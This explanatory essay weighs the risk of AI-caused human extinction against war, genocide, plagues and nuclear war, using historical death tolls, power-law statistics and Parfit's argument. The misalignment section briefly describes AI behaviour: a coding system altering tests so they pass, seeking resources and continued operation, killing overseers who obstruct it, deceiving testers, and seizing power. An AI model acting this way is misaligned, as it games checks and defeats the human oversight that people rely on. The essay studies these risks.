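# Could AI Cause Human Extinction? The Risk Compared with War, Genocide, Pandemics and Nuclear Conflict

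## Mass death, collapse, takeover and extinction: what is being compared

In May 2023 a group of computer scientists, company executives and other public figures signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). They agreed that the world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", along with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three leading AI companies, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

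The signatories ranked AI as a priority, but they gave no probability or death toll and did not say that AI is as likely as nuclear war to kill people. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued that the world had cooperated to reduce the nuclear danger and should now put the same effort into AI.

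The wording is also lopsided. The signatories apply "extinction" only to AI, so they compare AI's worst outcome with the full range of pandemics and nuclear wars, most of which would leave the great majority of people alive. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how far apart those outcomes are.

Later warnings are just as imprecise. In September 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on a warning about literal extinction. On the same day, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) pointed out that people who talk about AI "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or humanity's loss of control over society, so two people can give the same probability of doom but disagree about whether anyone would die.

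### Six outcomes

The terms below overlap, and one event could fit several of them. For each term, the right-hand column gives a case in which that outcome occurs without another that people often assume comes with it.

| Term | Meaning | A case in which it comes apart from another outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | An event that kills a large share of humanity; one common threshold is 10% within five years | A pandemic kills one person in eight, and governments, harvests and trade carry on |
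| Civilisational collapse | The loss of states, industry and trade across the world, with survivors who may recover | Power grids, shipping and governments fail everywhere, and villages that grow their own food live on |
| Human extinction | The death of every human being, with no one left to rebuild the population | An asteroid kills everyone, and no AI system plays any part |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential | Billions of people live on under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow |
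| AI takeover | AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, whether or not people die | AI systems command the armies and the police, and keep the population fed |
| Disempowerment | Humans remain alive but without control over their collective future | Officials and voters hand over one decision after another until they cannot take them back, and no system ever seizes anything |

Researchers disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, reports two thresholds. One is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the other is the death of 10% of the world's population. In today's population of about 8.3 billion, 10% is 830 million deaths, 83 times the lower figure. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which estimates say killed between 17.4 million and 100 million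 people, meets only the first threshold.

The five-year limit comes from a 2022 tournament in which subject experts and experienced forecasters estimated the risk of various disasters. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether anything in recorded history would meet this standard, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

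Writers also define extinction differently. The tournament's organisers counted any fall below 5,000 people as extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a catastrophe that eliminates virtually everyone and leaves the survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the strict biological sense, in which no living human remains. They treat humanity losing the ability to reproduce as a separate event, which leads to extinction only given further assumptions about biology and the technology still available. A fall to 4,000 healthy survivors would therefore be extinction under the tournament's definition but not under theirs.

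"Existential catastrophe" is the broadest and most confusing of these terms. The philosopher Toby Ord divides it into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The reference entry *Existential catastrophe* explains that a collapse counts only if it is both global and irreversible. Forecasters have used the term more loosely. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview about the tournament, Karger treats the death of a tenth of humanity as a type of existential catastrophe, although the survivors could well recover.

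Irreversibility is also hard to judge, because nobody living through a collapse could know that it was permanent. The philosopher Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should depend on how events actually turn out or on the prospects at the time. A ruined society that recovers after a thousand years never suffered an existential catastrophe under the first definition, but under the second it may have suffered one and recovered by luck. Sienicki and Sienicki define irreversibility by actual outcomes, and hold that a low chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible.

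### How many people each death rate leaves

If a fraction *d* of *N* people die, *N* × (1 − *d*) survive. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for 1 July 2026 as 8,300,678,395 people.

A death rate of 90% would leave about 830 million people, fewer than in 1804, when the world's population first reached one billion (Global Issues, *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion*, 2026). A death rate of 99% would leave about 83 million, which was roughly the world's population at some time between 1000 BC (50 million) and 500 BC (100 million), according to historical estimates compiled by the U.S. Census Bureau. A death rate of 99.99% would leave about 830,000, fewer than the compilation's lowest estimate for 10,000 BC, one million.

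The starting figure is less certain than these results suggest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world population at 8.2 billion for the same month, roughly 100 million below the United Nations projection. That difference is larger than the number of people who would survive a catastrophe that killed 99% of the population.

Whether the survivors of a disaster could carry on depends on more than how many there are. If 830,000 people survived at random, a city of one million would hold a hundred of them, most of them strangers and few with any farming experience. If the same number survived because the disaster missed one large island, they would still have their families, schools and hospitals. The people of 1000 BC lived in working communities and knew how to feed themselves, but the survivors of a modern disaster might not.

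The last stage before extinction also differs greatly from the earlier ones. Each additional nine in the death rate divides the survivors by ten, and it takes ten nines, or 99.99999999%, to bring 8.3 billion people below one. The people still alive at each stage are those least affected by the cause of death, because they live somewhere remote, resist the disease or found shelter in time. ÓhÉigeartaigh stresses that whatever caused extinction would have to kill people across the whole range of environments humans inhabit, and that human efforts to understand and counter the threat would also have to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would still need another mechanism to kill everyone who was left.

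They express the point as a conditional probability. Let *F* be some hazardous process and *Q* the probability that at least some humans survive it. Then the chance that the process occurs and ends in extinction is

P(*F*) × (1 − *Q*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a war has a 20% chance of happening and would leave survivors in 999 cases out of 1,000. It contributes 0.02% to the risk of extinction. A different disaster with only a 1% chance of happening, but with survivors in just half of all cases, contributes 0.5%, which is 25 times as much. So someone can think nuclear war is far more likely than an AI disaster and still consider AI the greater extinction risk. However, they would need to argue that *Q* is low for AI, and evidence that AI is dangerous in general is not enough to show this.

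### Misalignment and superintelligence

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing out their aims by hand. They score a system's behaviour over an enormous number of attempts, while an automatic procedure adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. If the score captures the intended aim imperfectly, or if the system later meets conditions unlike those of its training, its behaviour can depart from what anybody wanted. For example, a programming system that scores well whenever a test passes might learn to alter the test. None of this requires consciousness or hostility, as Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise. They add that extra resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action can be useful for many objectives, so a system could come into conflict with its supervisors without having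 conflict as a goal. They say this depends on the system and its constraints, and they deny that every capable AI must seek power.

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning, research and persuasion. Scribner reports that Altman told Axios that current models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities"; a superintelligence would be superhuman in almost all of them. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, to come first. One feared path from there to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors faster than people can understand them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may excel at mathematics yet have little influence outside the setting in which people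 use it. They therefore also examine a system's autonomy, access to tools and institutions, persistence and strategic competence. They do not think that every AI catastrophe requires superintelligence, since a narrower system could do great harm in the wrong hands. Extinction would be harder to cause, and the AI scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh links most directly to it is loss of control over a system with superhuman strategic planning.

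### Three routes to mass death

People could use AI as a weapon. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes AI making warfare more powerful than ever before and speeding up sciences such as biology in ways that increase their dangers. The system may work exactly as its user wishes, so aligning it better with those wishes would not prevent the harm. Human attackers usually want somebody to survive, which makes extinction by this route less likely. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks and tried to make a weapon of anthrax, is about the closest to an exception on record, and even it wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. Such a group might still fail to protect its members from what it had released.

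If a group used AI to develop a pathogen, the resulting deaths would count as both AI and pandemic deaths. The categories in the 2023 statement overlap, so anyone who adds up separate estimates for each risks counting some deaths twice.

An AI system could instead act against human intentions and kill people because their deaths served its aims. For example, a misaligned system might kill the people overseeing it if their oversight got in its way. No human would have to want this outcome, so the reasons human attackers usually have for sparing their own side would not necessarily apply. The system might have other reasons to spare people, depending on its aims.

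Finally, people could die as a by-product of activity that has another purpose. ÓhÉigeartaigh's example is an AI system that modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale and is indifferent to whether humans survive. Humans have done something similar to other species by clearing forests and polluting rivers, mostly without wanting any species to disappear. Companies or states competing through AI could also cause such deaths without an AI takeover. There would be no enemy surrender or achieved war aim to bring the deaths to an end. But nobody would be hunting for survivors, and a community that the activity never reached could outlast it.

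### What each kind of evidence can settle

The claim that AI could kill everyone combines a series of smaller claims. In Sienicki and Sienicki's version, a hazardous process starts, has large physical effects, spreads, continues despite attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation and then overcomes the remaining means of survival or recovery. They hold that each step needs its own argument, and different kinds of evidence bear on different steps.

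Historians can establish roughly how many people past wars, genocides and plagues killed, and often why the killing stopped. They have no past human extinction or conflict with a superintelligent opponent to study, so the historical record is a better guide to the familiar threats than to AI. Scientists who model nuclear war or epidemics can go beyond the record by estimating how many people would die under stated conditions. Their estimates are only as accurate as the inputs, and nobody has been able to measure some of these, such as the amount of smoke that would rise from hundreds of burning cities.

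Theorists of AI ask what a highly capable system with certain aims would have reason to do. A sound argument of this kind can refute easy reassurances, such as the idea that a machine without hatred must be harmless, but it cannot establish that anyone will build a system with those aims and abilities. Tests and incidents are direct evidence on that question because they involve real systems. These systems are weaker than the ones in the extinction argument, though, and an AI that deceives its testers or breaks into a computer network has completed only the early steps towards extinction. Good behaviour in tests is also limited evidence of safety, since conditions may be quite different once people rely on the system.

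Moral philosophers address how much worse it would be for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. Their answers affect how small a probability deserves attention, but not the probability itself. People turn to forecasts for that. Forecasts are a useful record of how informed people weigh the evidence and how widely they differ, but they contain no new observations of the danger. Hinton, who has offered his own figure, told CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling".

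## What wars, genocides and plagues have done, and what the record can predict

As far as historians can tell, no war, genocide or plague has killed much more than a fifth of the world's population at the time, though several have killed most of the people within their reach. The table gives both shares for seven of the best-known cases. The figures are ranges because nobody counted the dead in most of these events.

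| Event | Deaths | Share of the population exposed | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1352 | 25–50 million in Europe, and more in Asia and North Africa | 25–50% of Europe | 6–13% from Europe alone; about a fifth on wider estimates |
| Collapse of the Indigenous population of the Americas, 1492–1600 | 39–72 million | 87–92%; older estimates 40–95% | About 10% |
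| Mongol conquests, 13th and 14th centuries | 20–60 million | Up to half in the worst-hit regions | 5–15% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17.4–100 million | 1–6%, since almost the whole world was exposed | 1–6% |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 48–85 million, including the Holocaust | About a sixth of the people of Poland | 2–4% |
| Holocaust, 1941–1945 | 5–6 million Jews | About two thirds of the Jews of Europe | 0.2–0.3% |
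| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | 500,000 to 1 million | About three quarters of the Tutsi in Rwanda | 0.01–0.02% |

The older totals are reconstructions. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combined 119 regional estimates to put the population of the Americas in 1492 at 60.5 million. Subtracting the about six million Indigenous people who remained by 1600 gave a loss of 54.5 million. This figure measures the fall in population rather than the number of deaths, since it leaves out people who were born and died in between. The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019) put the loss at a tenth of humanity.

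The usual estimate that the Black Death killed half of Europe's population rests on a few regions with good written records, as Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*. Many of those records come from towns, where plague may have been deadlier, but at least three quarters of every region's population lived in the countryside.

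The Mongol total is even less certain. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) point out in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* that historians use "the Mongol invasions" for many separate wars over two centuries, so comparing them with a single six-year war makes the Middle Ages look deadlier than they were. *The Extinction Tournament* puts the toll at a fifth of humanity, which would mean nearly 80 million deaths, well above the usual range. Cirillo and Taleb also doubt the 13 million deaths that historians often attribute to the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. That figure is based on tax records, and the fall in recorded taxpayers may partly reflect a loss of tax collectors rather than deaths. In their own data, the highest share of the world's population killed is 19%, for the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, which lasted most of a century.

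The two genocides killed the smallest shares of the world's population of any events in the table, but they are among the worst when measured by the share of the targeted people who died. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about nine in ten of Poland's Jews, most of them in 1942 and 1943. The Indigenous population of the Americas fell by the same proportion, but over a century.

### What stopped the killing

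For most of history, distance protected a large part of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb remark that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but nobody in Australia, and the Black Death could not cross the Atlantic. Izdebski and colleagues used pollen from lakes and bogs to show that the plague even missed places within Europe. Medieval farming needed many workers, so a region that lost half its people should have grown less grain and left less cereal pollen. They compared 1,634 samples from 261 sites, covering the century before the plague and the century after. Cereal pollen fell in southern Sweden and forest grew back over abandoned fields in central Italy, but farming expanded in Poland. Pollen is only indirect evidence of deaths, but shortening the comparison to 50 years changed the direction of the result in just one of 21 regions.

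Immunity also limited the death toll. Koch and colleagues report that a disease new to the Americas typically killed about 30% of the people it reached. If eight such diseases arrive in turn and each kills 30% of those left, about 6% of the original population survives (0.7⁸). This is roughly what happened, with war, slavery and famine making the epidemics worse. Even so, the collapse was far from extinction. Reducing a population of 60.5 million to less than one person would take 51 such epidemics, with no births and no immunity in between. But later generations were exposed to the diseases in childhood and became immune to most of them.

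The 1918 influenza reached almost every country, but most people who caught it recovered, and the virus began to run out of people it could infect. Isolation also protected places where governments imposed it in time. American Samoa closed its harbours and had no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

Human killers have also had reasons to stop. Mongol armies massacred cities that resisted but often spared those that surrendered, and kept craftsmen and engineers alive to use their skills. According to the traditional account, the minister Yelü Chucai talked the Mongol court out of turning northern China into pasture by working out how much tax its farmers could pay. Spanish colonists in the Americas depended on Indigenous labour and tribute, so the epidemics were a loss to them too. In the Second World War the Allies wanted Germany and Japan to surrender,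 and after the surrenders they occupied both countries and helped to feed them.

Genocide is the closest thing in the record to a systematic attempt to kill everyone. The Nazi state registered its victims, deported them by rail and built camps to kill them. In Rwanda, Hutu extremists set up roadblocks and used the ethnic entries on identity cards to pick out Tutsi. They also killed Hutu who opposed them. But the organisers of both genocides targeted particular groups and meant their own people to live. They could hardly have done otherwise, because they relied on many railwaymen, policemen, clerks, farmers and neighbours to carry out the killing.

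Military defeat ended both the Holocaust and the genocide in Rwanda. Allied armies ended the Holocaust by conquering the territory where it was taking place. Some Jews had escaped by then, including more than 7,000 who crossed from Denmark to Sweden in 1943. Foreign governments did little to stop the genocide in Rwanda, which ended when the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army formed in exile, won the civil war. In both cases, rescue depended on people whom the killers could not reach. Cirillo and Taleb think distance no longer protects anyone in this way, because a local conflict can now start a world war and people have the weapons to wipe out the whole human population.

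### Heavy tails

The sizes of wars follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most events are small and a few are so large that they dominate the total. People's heights, by contrast, cluster around an average. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary United States where the average height is still about 1.7 metres but heights are distributed like the sizes of wars. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring these people one at a time could believe for years that everyone was short.

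The best-known heavy-tailed distribution is the power law. The probability of an event of size *x* is proportional to

*x*^(−α),

and the chance that an event is *at least* as large as *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−(α−1)). The smaller α is, the heavier the tail.

Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only battle deaths. The median war killed 7,900 soldiers, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. A power law with α = 1.53 was a plausible fit for the 51 wars that killed more than about 7,000. Under that power law, wars with at least ten times a given death toll are about 30% as common as wars with at least that toll. Clauset's simulations gave a 43% chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War in any hundred years.

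The same simulations bear on the "long peace", the fall in the number of large wars after 1945. Clauset counted 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939 but only five from 1940 to 2003. However, 62% of the histories simulated with a constant underlying risk contained a lull as long and as quiet as this one. The lull would have to continue for about another century before statisticians could confidently rule out luck. There have been too few large wars to tell whether efforts to prevent war have worked.

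*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines why some wars grow so large. The researchers treated each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by some factor, and measured 1,415 of these factors in civil wars between 1946 and 2008. A tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. A conflict that happens to have several rises in a row becomes enormous, and without this kind of escalation their model could not produce wars as large as the real ones. Very large civil wars tended to die down, but wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. The result for wars between states is based on only 97 factors from 18 conflicts.

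Cirillo and Taleb went back much further, to 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, civilians included. They scaled the death tolls up to the present world population and found a tail so heavy that the average size of a war appeared to be infinite. Taken literally, that would make the end of humanity a matter of time. But no war can kill more people than there are, so the true average must be finite. To estimate it they stretched the scale. If *L* is the smallest war under study and *H* is the world's population, a death toll *y* becomes

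*z* = *L* − *H* × log((*H* − *y*) / (*H* − *L*)).

The researchers rescaled war death tolls so that those of ordinary wars barely changed, but a toll approaching the whole population went to infinity. They fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the rescaled data, then converted the result back to deaths. For wars that killed at least 145,000 people in present-day terms, the average was 17.7 million deaths in the historical record and 36.9 million under the fitted curve. The record understates the danger because it is too short to include the worst wars that the curve allows for.

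They also checked whether bad data could explain the result. When they removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, the apparent average was still infinite in more than 99% of trials. Like Clauset, they found no reliable trend towards peace, since wars that kill at least five million people have come about 93 years apart on average, with wide variation. Because the two studies used such different data, their agreement is fairly strong evidence for the heavy tail, but much weaker evidence about wars larger than any so far.

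### Reading off the chance of extinction

ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that anything able to cause human extinction must have been either very rare or unprecedented. Because direct evidence is lacking, some critics of AI risk fit a power law to smaller disasters and extend the curve. One such calculation starts from forecasts of small AI disasters and gives a 0.004% chance (1 in 25,000) that an AI malfunction will cause human extinction by 2100.

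The method is simple. First, estimate how often small disasters will happen. In Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on a public forecasting site, 136 forecasters gave a combined probability of 80% to a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Then choose an exponent for the tail, and work out how likely a disaster that kills 100 people is to be one that kills 8.3 billion, which is 83 million times as many. With Clauset's exponent for war the answer is

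83,000,000^(−0.53) ≈ 0.006%.

With only one or two such disasters in the rest of the century, the risk of extinction would be close to the published figure. But nobody has measured the exponent for AI disasters. If it were 1 instead of 0.53, the chance of extinction per disaster would drop to 1 in 83 million, and if it were 0.3, the chance would rise to 0.4%. The starting point is also doubtful, because a software failure could cost a billion dollars without killing anybody.

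War is a better test of the method because the data are real. By Clauset's estimates, a war as large as the Second World War happens about once in 161 years, and one in 27 of these would be 500 times larger, enough to kill 8.3 billion people. That works out to roughly a 2% chance of extinction per century. Clauset does not draw this conclusion, and it is hard to believe, because battle deaths alone would have to equal the world's population, and an army that had lost 99% of its soldiers would have too few left to keep escalating the war.

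In *Can a war cause human extinction* (2023), Vasco Grilo tested how much the estimated risk of extinction from war depends on the distribution fitted to past deaths. Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years since 1816, measured by combatant deaths as a share of the world's population. A power law gave a 0.0122% chance of extinction per year, almost exactly what the researcher Stephen Clare had obtained from earlier work on war sizes. The median of the 100 best-fitting distributions was about 6 in 100 trillion. Among the 102 distributions that fitted the data almost perfectly, the annual risk ranged from zero to 15.7%.

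With a range that wide, the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of curve rather than on the record of past wars. Clauset told Grilo that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science", and said the measure of fit was unsuitable for heavy-tailed data. Grilo accepted that the estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. In a contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo recommends methods that respect the upper limit on deaths and warns against naive extrapolation.

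A power law can also fail at the lower end. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay on the statistician Jacob Steinhardt's blog, looks at disasters of all kinds since 1500. Those that killed 1% of the world's population came about twice a century, and those that killed 10% about once in five centuries, so a disaster ten times as deadly was ten times as rare. If this pattern held for smaller disasters, those that killed 0.1% would have happened about 20 times a century, but the actual rate was eight. An error of more than a factor of two in a range with plenty of data leaves little reason to trust the curve for disasters so deadly that there are no data.

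Critics sometimes use the power law to work backwards from an estimate of extinction risk to the chance of a smaller disaster. The average α in published studies of war deaths is 1.60, and the exponent for events of *at least* a given size is α − 1, or 0.60. Raising 0.1 to that power shows that 25% of disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone. If the risk of extinction from AI is 6% over ten years, the chance of the smaller disaster is therefore 24%. Critics who mistakenly use α itself as the exponent get a share of 2.5% and an impossible chance of 239%. Even 24% is far higher than many people who fear extinction would accept. They expect an AI disaster either to stay small or to kill everyone, so they have to reject the power law altogether.

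### Whether past disasters are the right comparison

There are some grounds for rejecting an estimate of extinction risk based on past wars. In the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction*, Clare conceded that the earlier estimate of nearly 1% by 2100 was too high, but argued that past and future wars do not come from the same distribution. About a third of the wars in the data took place before 1900, when nobody could have fought across four continents. Machine guns, bombers and globalisation then changed how large a war could become, and nuclear and biological weapons may have done so again. Clare also found it incredible that today's world would have an extinction-level war only once in 15 trillion years. Grilo replied that protection has improved along with weapons, and that the share of humanity dying in conflicts shows no clear trend over six centuries.

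The choice of comparison matters even more for AI. A record of accidents is a poor guide to an adaptive threat, meaning one that observes the results of its actions and changes its method. Car crashes and factory accidents have never killed more than a tiny share of humanity in a year, but this does not show that a superintelligence would be safe, because a superintelligence, unlike a car, could make plans.

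I don't think this objection rules out the historical record entirely, since human enemies also adapt, and the data on war and genocide include many of them. Those enemies were held back mostly by their limited reach, their need for other people and their wish for someone to survive. The record is therefore misleading about AI to the extent that an AI system would be free of these limits, and we can't tell from death tolls whether it would be.

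Another response is to look for better comparisons. Freitas Groff (2023) collected several sets of past events, known as reference classes, that might resemble the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and worked out how often each had ended in something like extinction:

| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly capable species | 0–67% | 6.7% |
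| Earlier inventions that people found threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Extrapolation from incidents with existing AI systems | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The first class includes the large mammals that disappeared soon after humans arrived, and island birds that died out after people introduced rats and other mammals. The estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. Freitas Groff offers these numbers as a starting point and expects readers to adjust them.

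How much they owe to assumption is clearest in the case of inventions. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. To get a higher figure, Freitas Groff used a standard statistical assumption under which *n* harmless inventions leave a risk of

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

for the next one. A list of 81 threatening inventions gives 0.6%, and a list of seven gives about 6%. An empty list would give 50%. The result therefore depends mainly on how many inventions one decides to call threatening.

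The comparison with other species has the advantage of including real extinctions, and it fits the fear that people could die as a by-product of something else. But humans may be able to study an AI, organise a defence or switch it off, whereas mammoths could do nothing comparable against hunters. Humans are also far more numerous and widespread than any of the lost species were. Freitas Groff acknowledges that biological extinctions may have different causes from an AI catastrophe. Our closest relatives might be a better match, but there is little evidence about them. Of roughly 18 species in the human genus, Freitas Groff judged that perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*, and thought even this too uncertain to add to the estimates.

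Conquest is a closer comparison in one respect, because both sides are human and can plan. The European conquest of the Americas shows that a society can lose nine tenths of its people after a more powerful one arrives, even when the newcomers would have preferred to keep them alive as workers. But most of these deaths were from disease, and a technological advantage alone would not have killed as many. Millions of Indigenous people also survived. Conquest therefore supports the fear of disempowerment better than the fear of extinction. The reference classes support the same conclusion, with an average of 16–26% for the share of humanity's present resources that AI might come to control, compared with about 0.03–4% for extinction.

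### Why the record could not contain an extinction

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that its risk of extinction is low. If a thousand planets each had a civilisation with a 50% chance of destroying itself, about 500 would survive, and historians on all of them could truthfully write that their species had never died out. Surviving historians could write the same if the chance were 1% or 90%. This is survivorship bias, in which the evidence comes only from cases that lasted long enough to produce it. It also complicates estimates of natural extinction rates, which rely on how long our species has existed.

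The bias affects smaller disasters too. In the Americas, epidemics often travelled ahead of European explorers, so some communities collapsed before anyone arrived who might have recorded their populations. Cirillo and Taleb have no data on wars in the Americas before European contact.

Grilo argues that survivorship bias makes little difference to estimates for war. A war that killed a tenth or even half of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it, and no such war appears in the data. In the worst year since 1816, combatant deaths came to 0.15% of the world's population. The argument works well for threats that can kill any number of people, because near misses should be much more common than extinctions. It does not work for a threat that would either fail early or kill everyone, because such a threat would leave no near misses in the record.

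## Why killing everyone is judged different from killing almost everyone

A threat that would either fail early or kill everyone deserves special attention only if killing everyone is much worse than killing nearly everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument for that view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and others have built on it, including Bostrom in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

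Parfit's claim depends on what would be lost besides the last survivors' lives. If only deaths counted, he would be wrong, because killing the 83 million survivors of the 99% war would add only about a hundredth as many deaths as the war itself.

### From lost lives to a lost future

Almost nobody disputes that the deaths in an extinction would be terrible. But Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many horribly and before their time. The difference is that if humanity survives, other people will outlive them.

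Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. Parfit noted that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Bostrom calculated that a population of a billion on Earth for a billion years, with each life lasting about a century, would amount to 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million for every person alive today. His larger estimates, up to 10⁵² lives, assume that humanity's descendants settle space and mostly run as software on computers.

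Even the smallest estimate of future lives, 10¹⁶, is enough to support Parfit's argument. Suppose that the loss of a future life is only a millionth as bad as a death. Losing 10¹⁶ future lives would then be as bad as ten billion deaths, which is more than a war that killed 99% of people would cause.

Extinction would also end human achievement. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* (2014), explains that Parfit was writing about progress in moral philosophy. Parfit thought religion had held the field back and that most of its discoveries might be still to come. Coghlan finds this too narrow and adds science, art, medicine, law and people's capacity to care for one another. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, describes humanity's future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. This part of the argument does not need an enormous number of future people,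 because a person could think it tragic for science and music to stop even if only a few more generations would have enjoyed them.

Humanity might recover from the 99% war but not from the 100% war. The 83 million survivors might rebuild, and their descendants might have nearly all the future that peace would have brought. Parfit's judgement therefore depends on *p*, the share of humanity's expected future that would remain after the 99% war. That war destroys 1 − *p* of the future, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining *p*. If the future matters far more than the immediate deaths, Parfit is right only when *p* is greater than a half. Someone who expects a 99% war to ruin civilisation for good should think it almost as bad as extinction.

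### Other ways to lose the future

If extinction is so bad because it destroys the future, anything else that permanently destroys most of the future is bad for the same reason. Bostrom therefore lists three other kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity might survive but never develop advanced technology, develop it and make permanently poor use of it, or start well and ruin its prospects later. He considers all three "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. Ord, in *The precipice* (2020), counts unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes for the same reason.

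This means that lasting disempowerment by AI could be as much of a concern as extinction. If permanent loss of control to AI systems would destroy 90% of the value of the future and is ten times as likely as extinction, it accounts for nine times as much expected loss. However, both the permanence and the 90% are assumptions. AI systems might keep people healthy and free in most of their daily lives, in which case someone who cares mainly about human welfare could think that little had been lost, while someone who thinks self-government is essential to a good future would disagree. For anyone concerned mostly with the people alive now, a comfortable life without political control is better than death.

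Under the wider definition, an AI could kill every human being without causing an existential catastrophe, provided that it went on to have a good enough future of its own. This is because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. Greaves likewise argues that an AI replacing *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint if it is both intelligent and sentient. If the AI had no conscious experience, Bostrom would count the result as a wasted future. Most people who worry about human extinction presumably have their own species in mind, and they would not be reassured by a good future for the AI that killed them.

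### Whether other people agree with Parfit

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction about what most people think. It replaced the 99% war with an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80% of the population, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe and extinction from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe or the one between the 80% catastrophe and extinction.

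The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The last described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression, and stated that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe. The table shows the percentage in each version who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater difference.

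| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
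| The future will be long and wonderful | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because sympathy for the victims draws attention to the immediate deaths, and partly because people forget about the long term. Reminding participants of the long term doubled the percentage who agreed with Parfit in both countries, which supports the second explanation. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with him after reading the reminder, so forgetting about the long term doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

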